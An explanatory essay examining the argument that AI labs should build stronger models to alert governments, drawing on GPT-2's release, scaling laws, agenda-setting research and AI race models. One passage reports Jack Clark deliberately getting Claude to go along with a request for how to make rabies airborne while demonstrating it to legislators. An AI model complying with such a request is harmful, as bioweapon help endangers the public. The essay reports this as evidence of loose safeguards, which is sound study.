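# Building more capable AI models to alert policymakers

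## What does it mean to build a stronger AI model in order to alert governments?

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a line or two of English in the same style for a page. OpenAI withheld the full version and published a much smaller one because it feared that people would use the program to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called this decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and suggested that governments measure more systematically how fast such systems were improving.

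Some people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI argue that a laboratory should build a powerful system partly so that governments can see it. They say officials discount warnings about systems that do not exist, because other problems are already hurting people and a forecast gives officials nothing to look at. A working system is harder to dismiss. In their view, somebody will eventually build one, so somebody careful should build it early, while it is still too weak to do great harm, and show it to lawmakers. This would give lawmakers some time to prepare before the dangerous version arrives.

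Building a stronger AI model to alert governments can work only if officials take the demonstration as a warning and not as an advertisement. The warning must also gain at least as much time as the careful developer loses by making the dangerous version arrive sooner. Most of the disagreement is about this second condition.

The premise about officials has some support from people who deal with them. According to AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, almost nobody in the US government as of 2025 took seriously AI companies' stated aim of building superintelligence. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, recalls the same difficulty in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), writing that AI resembled the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency to anyone who looked only at what it could do at the time. He adds that even willing officials would have struggled to design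 good rules for effects nobody had yet seen. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and signed the GPT-2 announcement, made a similar argument in a 2025 interview. According to Ojha's summary in *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, he said that governments, the public and even researchers cannot imagine systems far outside human intuition, and he predicted that governments would step in once AI began to feel powerful.

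### What a developer builds

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that takes some text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. It writes by picking a likely word, adding it to the text, and repeating the process. It has 1.5 billion parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that determine how it turns text into probabilities.

Training means finding good values for those parameters. They start out random, and the model's guesses are worthless. A computer runs the model over a passage of real text, compares its guess for each next word with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right word more probable. It does this over billions of words. OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to guess the next word, using text from 8 million web pages. But guessing the next word on a page that gives a French sentence and then its English translation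 is practice in translation, and the web has examples of many other tasks.

Researchers score the guesses with a number called the loss. For each word in the text, they take the probability $p$ that the model gave to that word coming next and compute $-\log p$, then average the results over the whole text. A lower loss means better prediction.

Scaling means making models more capable by training larger ones on more data with more computing power. Computing power, usually called compute, is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals.

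People invest in scaling because its average effect is predictable. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, describe the regularities, known as scaling laws, that link a model's loss to its size, its data and its compute. On logarithmic axes the points fall on a straight line, which is to say that they follow a power law:

$$L = a\,C^{-b}$$

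Here $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the compute, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that researchers estimate from models they have already trained. If $b$ were 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would cut the loss by about 11 per cent, and another tenfold increase would cut the remaining loss by another 11 per cent. The rule holds only if the developer also increases model size and data. If either runs short, the gains shrink.

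It is much harder to predict what a lower loss will let a model do. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the 13-billion version and 80 per cent for the 175-billion version. The test scores would have given a developer who stopped at 6 billion no reason to expect that a larger model could add. This supports the case for demonstrations on technical grounds, because for some skills the only sure way to learn whether a larger model has them is to train it.

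A frontier model is one with general capability at or near the highest reached so far. Training one is expensive. Ganguli and colleagues cite an estimate of several million dollars for GPT-3, whereas about ten years earlier a graduate student had trained one of the larger models of the day on a desktop machine for a few thousand. The cost keeps the number of frontier developers small, and three are most relevant here. OpenAI made the GPT models and released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was founded in 2021 by seven people who had left OpenAI, according to YesPress' profile *Jack Clark*. Google DeepMind is Google's main AI laboratory and grew in part out of DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014.

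### Who gets to see it

A capability demonstration shows an audience a working system to prove what AI can now do. The developer does not have to release anything, since it can invite officials into a room and let them try the model. How the company gives access to the model determines whether anyone else can check what the officials saw.

When a developer releases a model with open weights, it publishes the model's parameters. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. When a company offers access through a website such as ChatGPT, or through an API, which connects other people's software to the model, the parameters stay on the company's machines. Users send text and get text back, and the company can refuse requests, keep records and close accounts. In a restricted release, the developer gives access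 only to selected users, such as a government agency or a team of security specialists.

Developers mix these. With GPT-2, OpenAI published successively larger versions and left time between them to study the effects, which is called a staged release, and meanwhile shared the two largest with chosen partners in AI and security. Governments can also get in before the public does. In August 2024 Anthropic signed a voluntary memorandum on testing with NIST, the US standards institute. Clark (2025), in written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, described the bargain: the company gets the government's expertise in assessing threats, and policymakers get an early view of the newest systems. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic and another of the people who signed the GPT-2 announcement.)

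Releasing the model's weights openly will convince anyone who tries it of what it can do, but will also equip rivals and criminals. A restricted release avoids most of that risk, but everyone without access has to trust the developer's account of the model's abilities.

### Why a developer builds it

A company makes at least two decisions about a model, whether to train it and whether to release it, and may have different reasons for each. It may also later give reasons that influenced neither decision. People who discuss the alerting argument often don't distinguish between these three kinds of reasons.

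In the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI explained at length why it was holding back the full model. It presented the training as ordinary research, a larger version of an earlier model, and did not claim to have trained GPT-2 to alert governments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made no such claim about the company's models in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, by which he meant AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Altman argued that deploying successively stronger models gives policymakers time to understand what is happening and to regulate it, which is a reason to release models gradually once they exist.

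Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) comes closer to giving a reason for training large models. Anthropic wrote that if future large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone must produce compelling evidence of the danger, and it expected this to be possible only by using large models. In the worst case, where safety proves unattainable, Anthropic saw its role as "sound[ing] the alarm" so that the world's institutions could act together. But it also said that it tried to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities at all, and it kept the first version of Claude, trained in the spring of 2022, for safety research instead of offering it to the public.

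Justifying a model after the fact is different from building it to alert governments. Amodei wrote in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that revealed serious risks to cybersecurity, had proved beyond doubt that AI models were now tools of national and global consequence. His claim is about what the model showed once it existed, and it doesn't establish whether Anthropic trained the model for that purpose.

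People confuse the wish to alert governments with four other motives for building stronger models. The first is safety research. Anthropic holds that many of the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems near human level, so researchers need such systems to study. The second is competition, since a developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals may want to reach dangerous capabilities before they do. The third is to avoid a hardware overhang, a stock of unused computing power that would allow a sudden jump in capability once someone used it. The fourth is money, since Ganguli and colleagues point out that scaling laws let a company estimate what a model will cost and sometimes what it will earn.

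The overhang is the least familiar of these and the easiest to confuse with alerting. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives the example of a ban on large training runs. Chips would keep accumulating during the ban, so whoever trained the next model afterwards would have far more to train it with. Altman used the same idea in *Planning for AGI and beyond* when he suggested that an early arrival of AGI might be safer than a late one. Unlike alerting, this doesn't depend on officials noticing anything, because the benefit comes from using the chips steadily.

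One version of the overhang argument, though, is about people's awareness of what AI can do. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that if developers leave abilities unused in existing models, people will underestimate AI for longer, and the change will be more abrupt when they find out. Conjecture, an AI safety company, quoted and criticized this argument in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), saying that drawing out those abilities itself speeds up AI.

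One way to distinguish the motives is to ask what a developer would do if it had only one of them. A developer that wanted only to alert governments would train a model and show it to officials, but would have no need to sell it. One that cared only about safety research could keep the model internal and never mention it. One that cared only about competing with other developers would train the next model whatever officials said, and one that wanted only revenue would sell the model to as many customers as it could. Real companies have several motives at once, so their conduct alone is seldom enough to establish why they built a model.

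### What counts as alerting a government

A demonstration could succeed in several senses. It may win attention, meaning that officials spend time on the subject in hearings, briefings and speeches. It may produce concern, meaning that officials come to believe the danger is real and that they should act on it. Or it may lead to binding action, meaning a rule that developers must obey or face consequences.

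Policymakers can pay attention to AI for years without making rules. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), a former US Senate staffer responded to OpenAI's policy proposals by saying that people had already said all of it at nine Senate sessions on AI policy held while she worked there in 2023 and 2024. She thought the problem was that nobody had built the mechanisms to carry out the ideas, not that the ideas were wrong.

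*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the head of CeSIA, a think tank that lobbies on AI risk, uses a finer scale with four steps. A policymaker first knows that serious people see a big problem, then becomes convinced that AI could threaten human survival, then pushes for safety, and finally does so even alone or at some personal cost. The piece estimates that 40 members of the US Congress, about 7 per cent, had publicly discussed AGI or the loss of human control over AI, and that roughly three had reached the top step. These are one advocate's estimates, and it tells readers to discount them for self-interest. A legislator can reach the top step without passing a law.

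Policymakers can also respond to a warning by worrying about a different risk. The same essay describes policymakers who started paying attention to AI in 2026 but, in the author's view, worried about the wrong risks. At the most recent G7 meeting, the main AI risk on the agenda was child safety. The ministers' declaration mentioned cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction but not loss of control.

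Binding action also varies in strength. The 2024 memorandum between Anthropic and NIST was voluntary, so it does not count. Amodei says Anthropic supported two state laws in 2025, SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York. These are binding, but he describes them as transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. In 2026 he asked for much more, including compulsory third-party testing of models above a certain amount of compute and a government power to block the release of models that fail. He also reported that many policymakers had become more open to acting, which counts as concern on the scale used here.

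## Why would a demonstration succeed where a forecast fails, and what could it cost?

The argument for building a strong model to alert governments has four premises, and it fails if any of them is false.

1. Governments discount abstract forecasts. This would be false if officials regularly acted on trends or expert warnings before anyone could show them a working system.
2. A working system persuades them. It doesn't if officials see the system and lose interest, or see it and mainly want one of their own.
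3. Earlier attention produces better policy. The extra years are worth little if interest fades before the danger arrives, or if officials write early rules for the wrong risk and then can't undo them.
4. The demonstration speeds up rivals by less than it speeds up governments. This fails whenever competitors turn what they have learned into stronger models faster than officials turn it into rules.

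Political scientists have spent decades studying why governments act on some problems and ignore others, and their work bears on the first three premises. There is some philosophy and a lot of game theory on the premise about rivals.

### How a problem reaches the agenda

Much of the political science starts from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which describes policymaking as three mostly separate streams. The first is the problems competing for officials' attention, the second is the solutions that experts and advocates have worked out, and the third is current politics, including who is in power, what interest groups want, and what officials take the public mood to be. Occasionally a policy window opens, a short period in which somebody can join the three streams and get a proposal onto the agenda. Kingdon called a person who puts time and money into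 doing this a "policy entrepreneur". A laboratory head who shows legislators a new model and hands them a draft bill is trying to act as a policy entrepreneur.

*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that statistics that track a problem, which Kingdon called indicators, are often too weak to get attention by themselves. Kingdon thought problems need "a little push", which may come from a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. A forecast is probably even weaker than an indicator, because it concerns harm that hasn't started. Spending an afternoon with a working model could give a policymaker that personal experience.

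The distinction between slow trends and sudden shocks isn't always clear, though. DeLeo and colleagues point to the 2009 swine flu and the 2014 Ebola epidemic, when case counts rose so quickly that they put the diseases on the agenda much as a disaster would. A fast enough run of AI test results might do the same without anyone building a model to alert policymakers.

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, narrowed Kingdon's idea of a push into something researchers could measure. He defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms a particular place or community, or reveals that it could be harmed, and that policymakers and the public learn about at almost the same time.

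A capability demonstration fits this definition only in part. It can be sudden and reveal a possible harm. But a private briefing fails the last condition, because the public doesn't find out along with the officials, and the harms of AI aren't concentrated in one place like those of an oil spill. Birkland's evidence in *After Disaster* also comes from real earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, whereas a model that writes fluent fake news in a laboratory hasn't hurt anyone yet. Birkland's work therefore gives good support to the claim that sudden, visible harm gets officials' attention, but much less to the claim that a harmless preview would.

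Even real disasters often change little. Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) found that most such events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. But DeLeo and colleagues add that many disasters never set off the mobilization that leads governments to consider new action. They write that a single event tends not to open a policy window, because windows open as similar experiences accumulate. If that holds for AI, one startling model is unlikely to open one.

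Two American examples show how much a shocking event's effect on policy depends on politics. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also get enormous attention but do not often lead to new policy, because people on each side of a bitter dispute quickly offer their own account of the problem and its solution.

A company that shows policymakers a frightening AI model doesn't control what they conclude from it. Birkland found that after an event, interest groups often try to expand the issue or contain it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces Kingdon's streams to an older theory, the "garbage can" model of 1972, in which organizations already have solutions and look for problems to attach them to. An official who already wants subsidies for chip factories may treat a powerful AI model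 as one more reason for them.

None of this lets a developer predict whether its demonstration will work. Birkland calls such events *potential* focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much force one will have. Kingdon's framework is also loose. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis acknowledge complaints that researchers define and measure its main terms inconsistently.

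### Whether earlier attention is better

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the best-known reason for wanting attention early. While a technology is young, society could change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is now known as Collingridge's dilemma.

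People who favour early demonstrations hope to escape Collingridge's dilemma by learning about a technology's harms while it is still easy to control. This could work if the developer shows the model only to officials. If it sells the model to millions of people, the customers, investors and habits that make control hard also arrive sooner. Collingridge doubted that people could foresee harms and preferred technologies and decisions that they could correct later.

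Attention also fades. DeLeo and colleagues cite the economist Anthony Downs, who in 1972 described a cycle in which the public becomes alarmed about a problem, then loses interest as it realises how much solving it would require. They say policy can be changed for roughly as long as the public and the media are paying attention. So a demonstration five years before the danger might lead to hearings that year, but people might have lost interest two years later. The exceptions are cases where officials built something lasting while they had the chance, as they did with aviation security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Passing a new law doesn't necessarily mean they have done so, since many laws passed after disasters merely send more money to existing programmes.

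### What competitors learn from a demonstration

A demonstration meant for officials also reaches other people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information, and distinguishes six ways information can travel and do harm.

The most obvious way information can cause harm is through detailed data, such as the genome of a deadly virus or, in AI, a model's weights. A developer can keep such data secret, but a general idea is harder to contain. Bostrom noted that merely showing something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, sometimes makes it more likely that somebody else will try to build it.

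A demonstration can prompt rivals to train similar models even if it reveals nothing about the method. Suppose a laboratory could spend 100 million dollars on a large training run, and the model would earn 500 million if it worked. The laboratory thinks the chance of that is 10 per cent, so the expected return is 50 million, less than the cost, and it doesn't train the model. Then a competitor demonstrates a model of that size. The laboratory now puts the chance at 80 per cent, which raises the expected return to 400 million, and it starts training.

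Drawing attention to an idea can do harm even when the idea is already public. Most of the many published methods lead nowhere interesting, so finding a promising one takes a long search, and a famous demonstration shortens it. Competitors may also copy how a successful laboratory organizes its work (a template hazard, in Bostrom's terms), or take the demonstration as a signal of how far ahead its maker is.

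The last of the six is the most difficult for the alerting argument. Bostrom pointed out that a vivid account can provoke reactions that the same facts in dry prose would not. Vividness is the main reason for preferring a demonstration to a forecast, but a public demonstration is as vivid to competitors and investors as it is to officials.

Bostrom also considered how fast the leader in a military technology should move. If the leader can't keep more than about one generation of weapons secret, racing ahead may only hurry both sides towards more destructive weapons without widening the lead. A leader that wants to stay ahead for as long as possible might therefore advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. For a careful AI laboratory that is ahead of its rivals, this is an argument against building the next model early, however good a warning that model would provide.

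He didn't try to measure these harms. He wrote that the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms, and that ignorance is often more dangerous than information. A developer can't fix the problem with conspicuous secrecy, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models part of this problem mathematically. In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and $\mu$, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

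The winner switches on its AI. With probability $s$ the AI works, and otherwise everyone suffers a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity. At $e=0$ the team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e=1$ it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all teams have chosen safety $s$ and one of them considers cutting its own safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$.

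- The cut raises the team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of a rival is worth $s-(1-e)s=es$, so the expected gain is $\varepsilon es/\mu$.
- The team would have won $1/n$ of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by $\varepsilon$. The expected cost is $\varepsilon/n$.

The team stops cutting when gain and cost are equal, which gives

$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

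or complete safety if the formula comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity mean less safety. A larger $\mu$ means more, because when talent varies a lot, skimping on precautions seldom changes who wins.

If each team knows its own capability $x$ but not its rivals', the equilibrium becomes $s(x)=x/(en-e+1)$, again with a ceiling of 1. Weaker teams therefore take more risks than stronger ones. But a reckless team wins only if all the others are weak too, which limits the danger.

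Finally, let every team know every capability. What matters then is the gap $\Delta$ between the best team and the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its safety to just below $s_{\text{top}}-\Delta$, where $s_{\text{top}}$ is the leader's safety. Winning at that level is worth about $s_{\text{top}}-\Delta$ to it, and letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s_{\text{top}}$. The leader can be as careful as it likes up to the point where the two are equal:

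$$s_{\text{top}}=\frac{\Delta}{e}$$

With full enmity and a capability gap of 0.1 between two teams, the leader's safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent, even if both teams are extremely capable. Disaster requires every team to be weak when teams know only their own capability, but it requires only two teams to be close in capability when they know everyone's. If capability varies widely, two teams are more likely to be close than every team is to be weak.

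The formulas give these chances of disaster when $\mu=2$ and $e=1$. They illustrate the mechanism and predict nothing about real laboratories.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% |
| Only their own | 33% | 50% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% |

A demonstration could move the race down this table. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the top row, because groups knew their own resources but not how hard AI was to build or which route would work. A working system that shows which route works would end that ignorance. If it persuades a third team to enter, the race also moves to the right.

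But more knowledge doesn't always mean more danger in this model. When enmity is low and talent varies little, teams can be safer knowing everyone's capabilities than knowing only their own, though knowing none is never more dangerous than either. With two teams and both $e$ and $\mu$ at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 per cent when teams know only their own capability and 67 per cent when they also know their rival's.

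In the model, a warning can also reduce the risk. Enmity, $e$, measures how bad a rival's success is compared with a disaster, so a demonstration that makes disaster look much worse than teams had supposed will lower it. Two teams with $\mu=2$ that know only their own capabilities face a 33 per cent risk of disaster. A demonstration that reveals everyone's capability raises the risk to 42 per cent, but if it also halves enmity, the risk falls to 23 per cent. A demonstration's effect on the race may therefore depend on whether it mainly shows rivals how powerful AI is or how dangerous it is.

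### When knowing more makes the race safer

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped that assumption and let luck play a part. In their model two states compete, and if $k_1$ and $k_2$ are their capabilities minus their safety, the chance that the first state wins is

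$$P_1=\frac{\exp(mk_1)}{\exp(mk_1)+\exp(mk_2)}$$

The parameter $m$ measures decisiveness, or how reliably a lead turns into victory. At $m=0$ the race is a coin toss. A state with a lead of 0.5 wins about 73 per cent of the time at $m=2$ and 99 per cent at $m=10$. As $m$ grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

Knowledge of a rival's capability has two effects. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has little to fear. If they learn they are close, they cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the harmful effect outweighs the other only in highly decisive races. In the example they plot, with high enmity, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness ($m$) reaches about 6, where a lead of 0.5 already wins 95 per cent of the time.

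AI may well be on the dangerous side of that line. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one and developers can see how effort turns into results. Scaling laws describe something close to that relationship between effort and results. A demonstration may also raise decisiveness by removing doubt about which approach will work. Emery-Xu and colleagues see reduced uncertainty having this effect in the development of the first atomic bomb. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons. As the uncertainty shrank, the United States put far more money into the bomb and relatively less into safety.

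The size of the lead matters too. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race, whereas the United States learned from the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 that it was in a close contest. Emery-Xu and colleagues use these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases can't also test it. A demonstration that reveals a huge lead might discourage rivals, but if it also shows them what to copy, the lead will shrink. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which also models such races, similarly finds that a weak laggard holds off on using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

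In one respect, the AI race looks worse than the races in these basic models. In the models, only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas a laboratory that comes second still trains and runs powerful AI systems. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions matter as well, the race became more dangerous, because each state got less of the benefit of its own caution.

Researchers disagree about whether fear of disaster would restrain anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the players continue however large the catastrophe, because the prospect of coming second removes the value of waiting. If so, even the most frightening demonstration wouldn't slow them. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Against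 racing to AGI* (2025) is also less fatalistic, and holds that one side's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. A developer who expects rivals to race whatever it does should consider that its own large model may be part of what makes them hurry.

The argument for alerting policymakers assumes that governments are outside the race and can step in to slow it down. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, however, governments are the racers. A demonstration that alerts a government might lead it to regulate the race or to join it with a much larger budget.

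### Counting the years

The premise about rivals depends on whether a demonstration gains more time than it loses. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that dangerous AI will arrive in year 10. Governments will notice the problem in year 8 and need four years to prepare, so they will be ready in year 12, two years late. A demonstration would make them notice in year 5, but it would also encourage rivals and bring the danger forward.

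| Case | Governments notice | Governments are ready | Danger arrives | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | Year 8 | Year 12 | Year 10 | 2 |
| Demonstration, rivals speed up by two years | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 8 | 1 |
| Demonstration, rivals speed up by four years | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 6 | 3 |
| Governments ignore it, rivals speed up by two years | Year 8 | Year 12 | Year 8 | 4 |

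If rivals speed up by two years, the demonstration saves a year, but if they speed up by four, it loses one. Even in the two-year case, if there is only a 50 per cent chance that governments heed the demonstration, the outcome is equally likely to be one year late or four years late. The average is 2.5 years late, which is worse than the two years late expected without a demonstration.

In general, let $g$ be the number of years by which governments would notice sooner, $a$ the number of years by which the danger comes forward, and $p$ the chance that governments pay attention. The demonstration reduces the average delay only if

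$$pg>a$$

Here $g$ is 3 and $a$ is 2, so the demonstration is worthwhile only if governments are more than two-thirds likely to listen. The threshold is this high because rivals' progress counts in full whether or not any official is persuaded. If $a$ is 4, the demonstration isn't worthwhile even if governments are certain to listen.

Someone who favours demonstrations can dispute $a$. If a competitor was about to build the same system anyway, the demonstration brings the danger forward by a few months at most, and even a modest chance that officials will heed it justifies it. They can also dispute the assumption in the last row of the table that officials who ignore the demonstration learn nothing until year 8. Faster progress might bring forward whatever would otherwise have alerted them. If that moves from year 8 to year 6, governments that ignored the demonstration would be ready in year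 10, two years late instead of four, and the average would drop to 1.5 years, which is better than with no demonstration.

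## Who gave this reason for scaling, and how good is the evidence?

Several of the people who built the first large language models said at the time that they wanted to warn governments about them. They gave this as a reason for publishing their work, testifying and briefing officials, but almost nobody gave it as a reason for training a larger model. The main exception is a passage Anthropic published in 2023, which lists producing evidence of danger last among four reasons for working with large models.

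Most of the evidence comes from Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI and then helped to found Anthropic. What they said at the time is better evidence than what they recalled later, when they knew how things had turned out. Their later accounts can also get dates wrong. Years afterwards, Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he still held a hypothesis from 2017, which he had set out in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it. OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018, so he has either the year or the model wrong. In any case, he remembers the document as a technical hypothesis, so his account is evidence of what he believed about scaling, not of why he wanted to do it.

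### Jack Clark's reasons for talking to governments

Clark ran policy at OpenAI in 2019 and later at Anthropic. On the day OpenAI announced GPT-2, he and his colleagues Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage recorded an interview, *whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*, for the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours. Clark said he spent perhaps half his time explaining technical trends to policymakers. He had found that they plan four or five years ahead but rarely meet anyone who can give them a coherent technical account of what will happen in those years.

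He compared the GPT-2 announcement to a lawn mower company that opens its publicity by admitting that the mower sometimes drips oil on the grass. He hypothesized that, because journalists already thought the press neglected this side of AI, a developer that gave them the story might get a better public discussion. Brundage added that researchers had withheld models before, but that it was new to do so openly and give misuse as the explicit reason, so that people would debate it.

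This is good evidence of how OpenAI chose to announce GPT-2, because they said it that same day. It doesn't show that OpenAI built GPT-2 to alert policymakers.

Clark described his work more fully in 2023. The first task he listed for Anthropic's policy team was to "proactively educate policymakers about the scaling trends of AI systems" and what those trends mean for safety. He had also demonstrated Claude to the Congressional AI Caucus, a group of members of Congress interested in AI. He deliberately made the system fail whenever he demonstrated it, and he recalled that this time he got it to go along with a request for how to make rabies airborne.

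Clark demonstrated a model's capabilities to legislators in order to worry them, and in this part of the record he comes closest to doing what the alerting argument recommends. But he used a model that Anthropic already had. He was showing how loose that model's safeguards were, and he didn't need a stronger model to do that.

Clark wrote this account because a reader had asked why *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic's statement of its strategy, hardly mentioned policy. Clark, who had helped edit the statement, explained that it was already long and that he couldn't find a way to include policy that didn't feel "inelegant / orthogonal". In *Anthropic*, his notes on the statement, Andy Matuschak also complained that it didn't discuss how the company would relate to governments. If alerting governments had been a main reason for training large models, Clark, as head of policy, should have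 had little trouble fitting it into the document that explained why Anthropic trained them.

### How OpenAI decided to build GPT-3

Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) gives the most detailed account of that decision. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* (2025), Hao has reported on AI since 2018 and is one of the few journalists to have gained access to OpenAI. She spoke to the company's leaders for the book.

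Hao interviewed Amodei in 2019, the year OpenAI announced GPT-2, so for that model she has his explanation from the time. He gave the safety research motive. His teams had been working on ways to train AI systems from human preferences, starting with the toy problem of teaching a simulated figure to do backflips, and he wanted to try the method on something less trivial. GPT-1 was too limited, so he worked with its creator, Alec Radford, to train larger versions. He told Hao he wanted a model strong enough "that we can really have a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences".

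GPT-3 was a harder case, because OpenAI had just warned the public about GPT-2 and a larger model could make the same dangers worse. Hao reports that Amodei argued OpenAI should scale its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, and that Altman agreed. The aim was to get far enough ahead that OpenAI would have time to make the model safe before a careless rival had a similar one.

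Increasing the lead required a larger model. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand of the best available chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once. At the time, researchers called a model large-scale if they had trained it on a few dozen chips. Some colleagues doubted that his plan would work. Others argued for smaller steps, which they thought would be more scientific and predictable.

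The other leaders who backed him had their own reasons. Ilya Sutskever wanted to test his ideas about scaling, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible. None of these four reasons involves governments. Seeking lead time even conflicts with alerting them, since the plan was to keep the model out of sight for a while. OpenAI could in principle have hidden GPT-3 from rivals and shown it to officials, but that isn't the plan Hao describes.

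She does report one case where people at OpenAI thought about training a bigger model to change Bill Gates's mind. Microsoft was considering its first investment in OpenAI in 2019, and Gates was the holdout. He wanted an AI that could digest books and answer questions about them. Some of the researchers wondered whether a larger model, trained to do things closer to that, might win him over. That April a few of them flew to Seattle and showed him an enlarged GPT-2, which swayed him just enough for the deal to go ahead. So the idea of building up a model to convince a sceptic did exist at OpenAI, but the sceptic in this case controlled money rather than policy.

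Hao published her account of the GPT-3 decision about five years later, by which time the people involved had fallen out badly. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 has called her an unreliable source on Anthropic, though this decision came before Anthropic existed.

Amodei's later account is compatible with hers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, in early 2025, he recalled that in 2019 and 2020 his group measured scaling trends on models that cost 1,000 to 10,000 dollars to train. They used these to forecast what would happen when models cost billions, and realized for the first time that AI would probably matter a great deal to national security. He said this convinced them that somebody had to build the technology properly, which is a different reason for scaling from alerting policymakers. He added that they left because they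 thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking this seriously. Fortune (2023) had given a similar reason, that he wanted to build a more trusted model. One of the people who left with him gave Hao a commercial reason for the timing. Training frontier models was going to keep getting more expensive, so a group that wanted to start a competitor was "on a clock".

### What Anthropic's leaders said in 2023

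Amodei came closest to giving alerting as a reason in his July 2023 statement to the US Senate, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023). He gave three reasons for developing AI despite thinking its risks were so severe. First, the benefits would be profound if developers could manage the risks. Second, if the United States gave the technology up, adversaries would get it instead. Third, the best protections against powerful AI often need powerful AI, so a company at the frontier is well placed to develop safety techniques "and also to see ahead and warn about risks, as I'm doing today".

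Warning is therefore on Amodei's list, but only in the last clause of his last answer. He seems to present it as something a frontier company is well placed to do, and he doesn't claim that Anthropic got to the frontier in order to do it. He was also speaking to senators, the people most likely to welcome the idea that he was there to warn them. "See ahead" suggests that a company with the newest model learns sooner what is coming and can report it, which is different from showing officials an alarming model. His main warning that day, about biological weapons, was itself a forecast based on what existing models could partly do.

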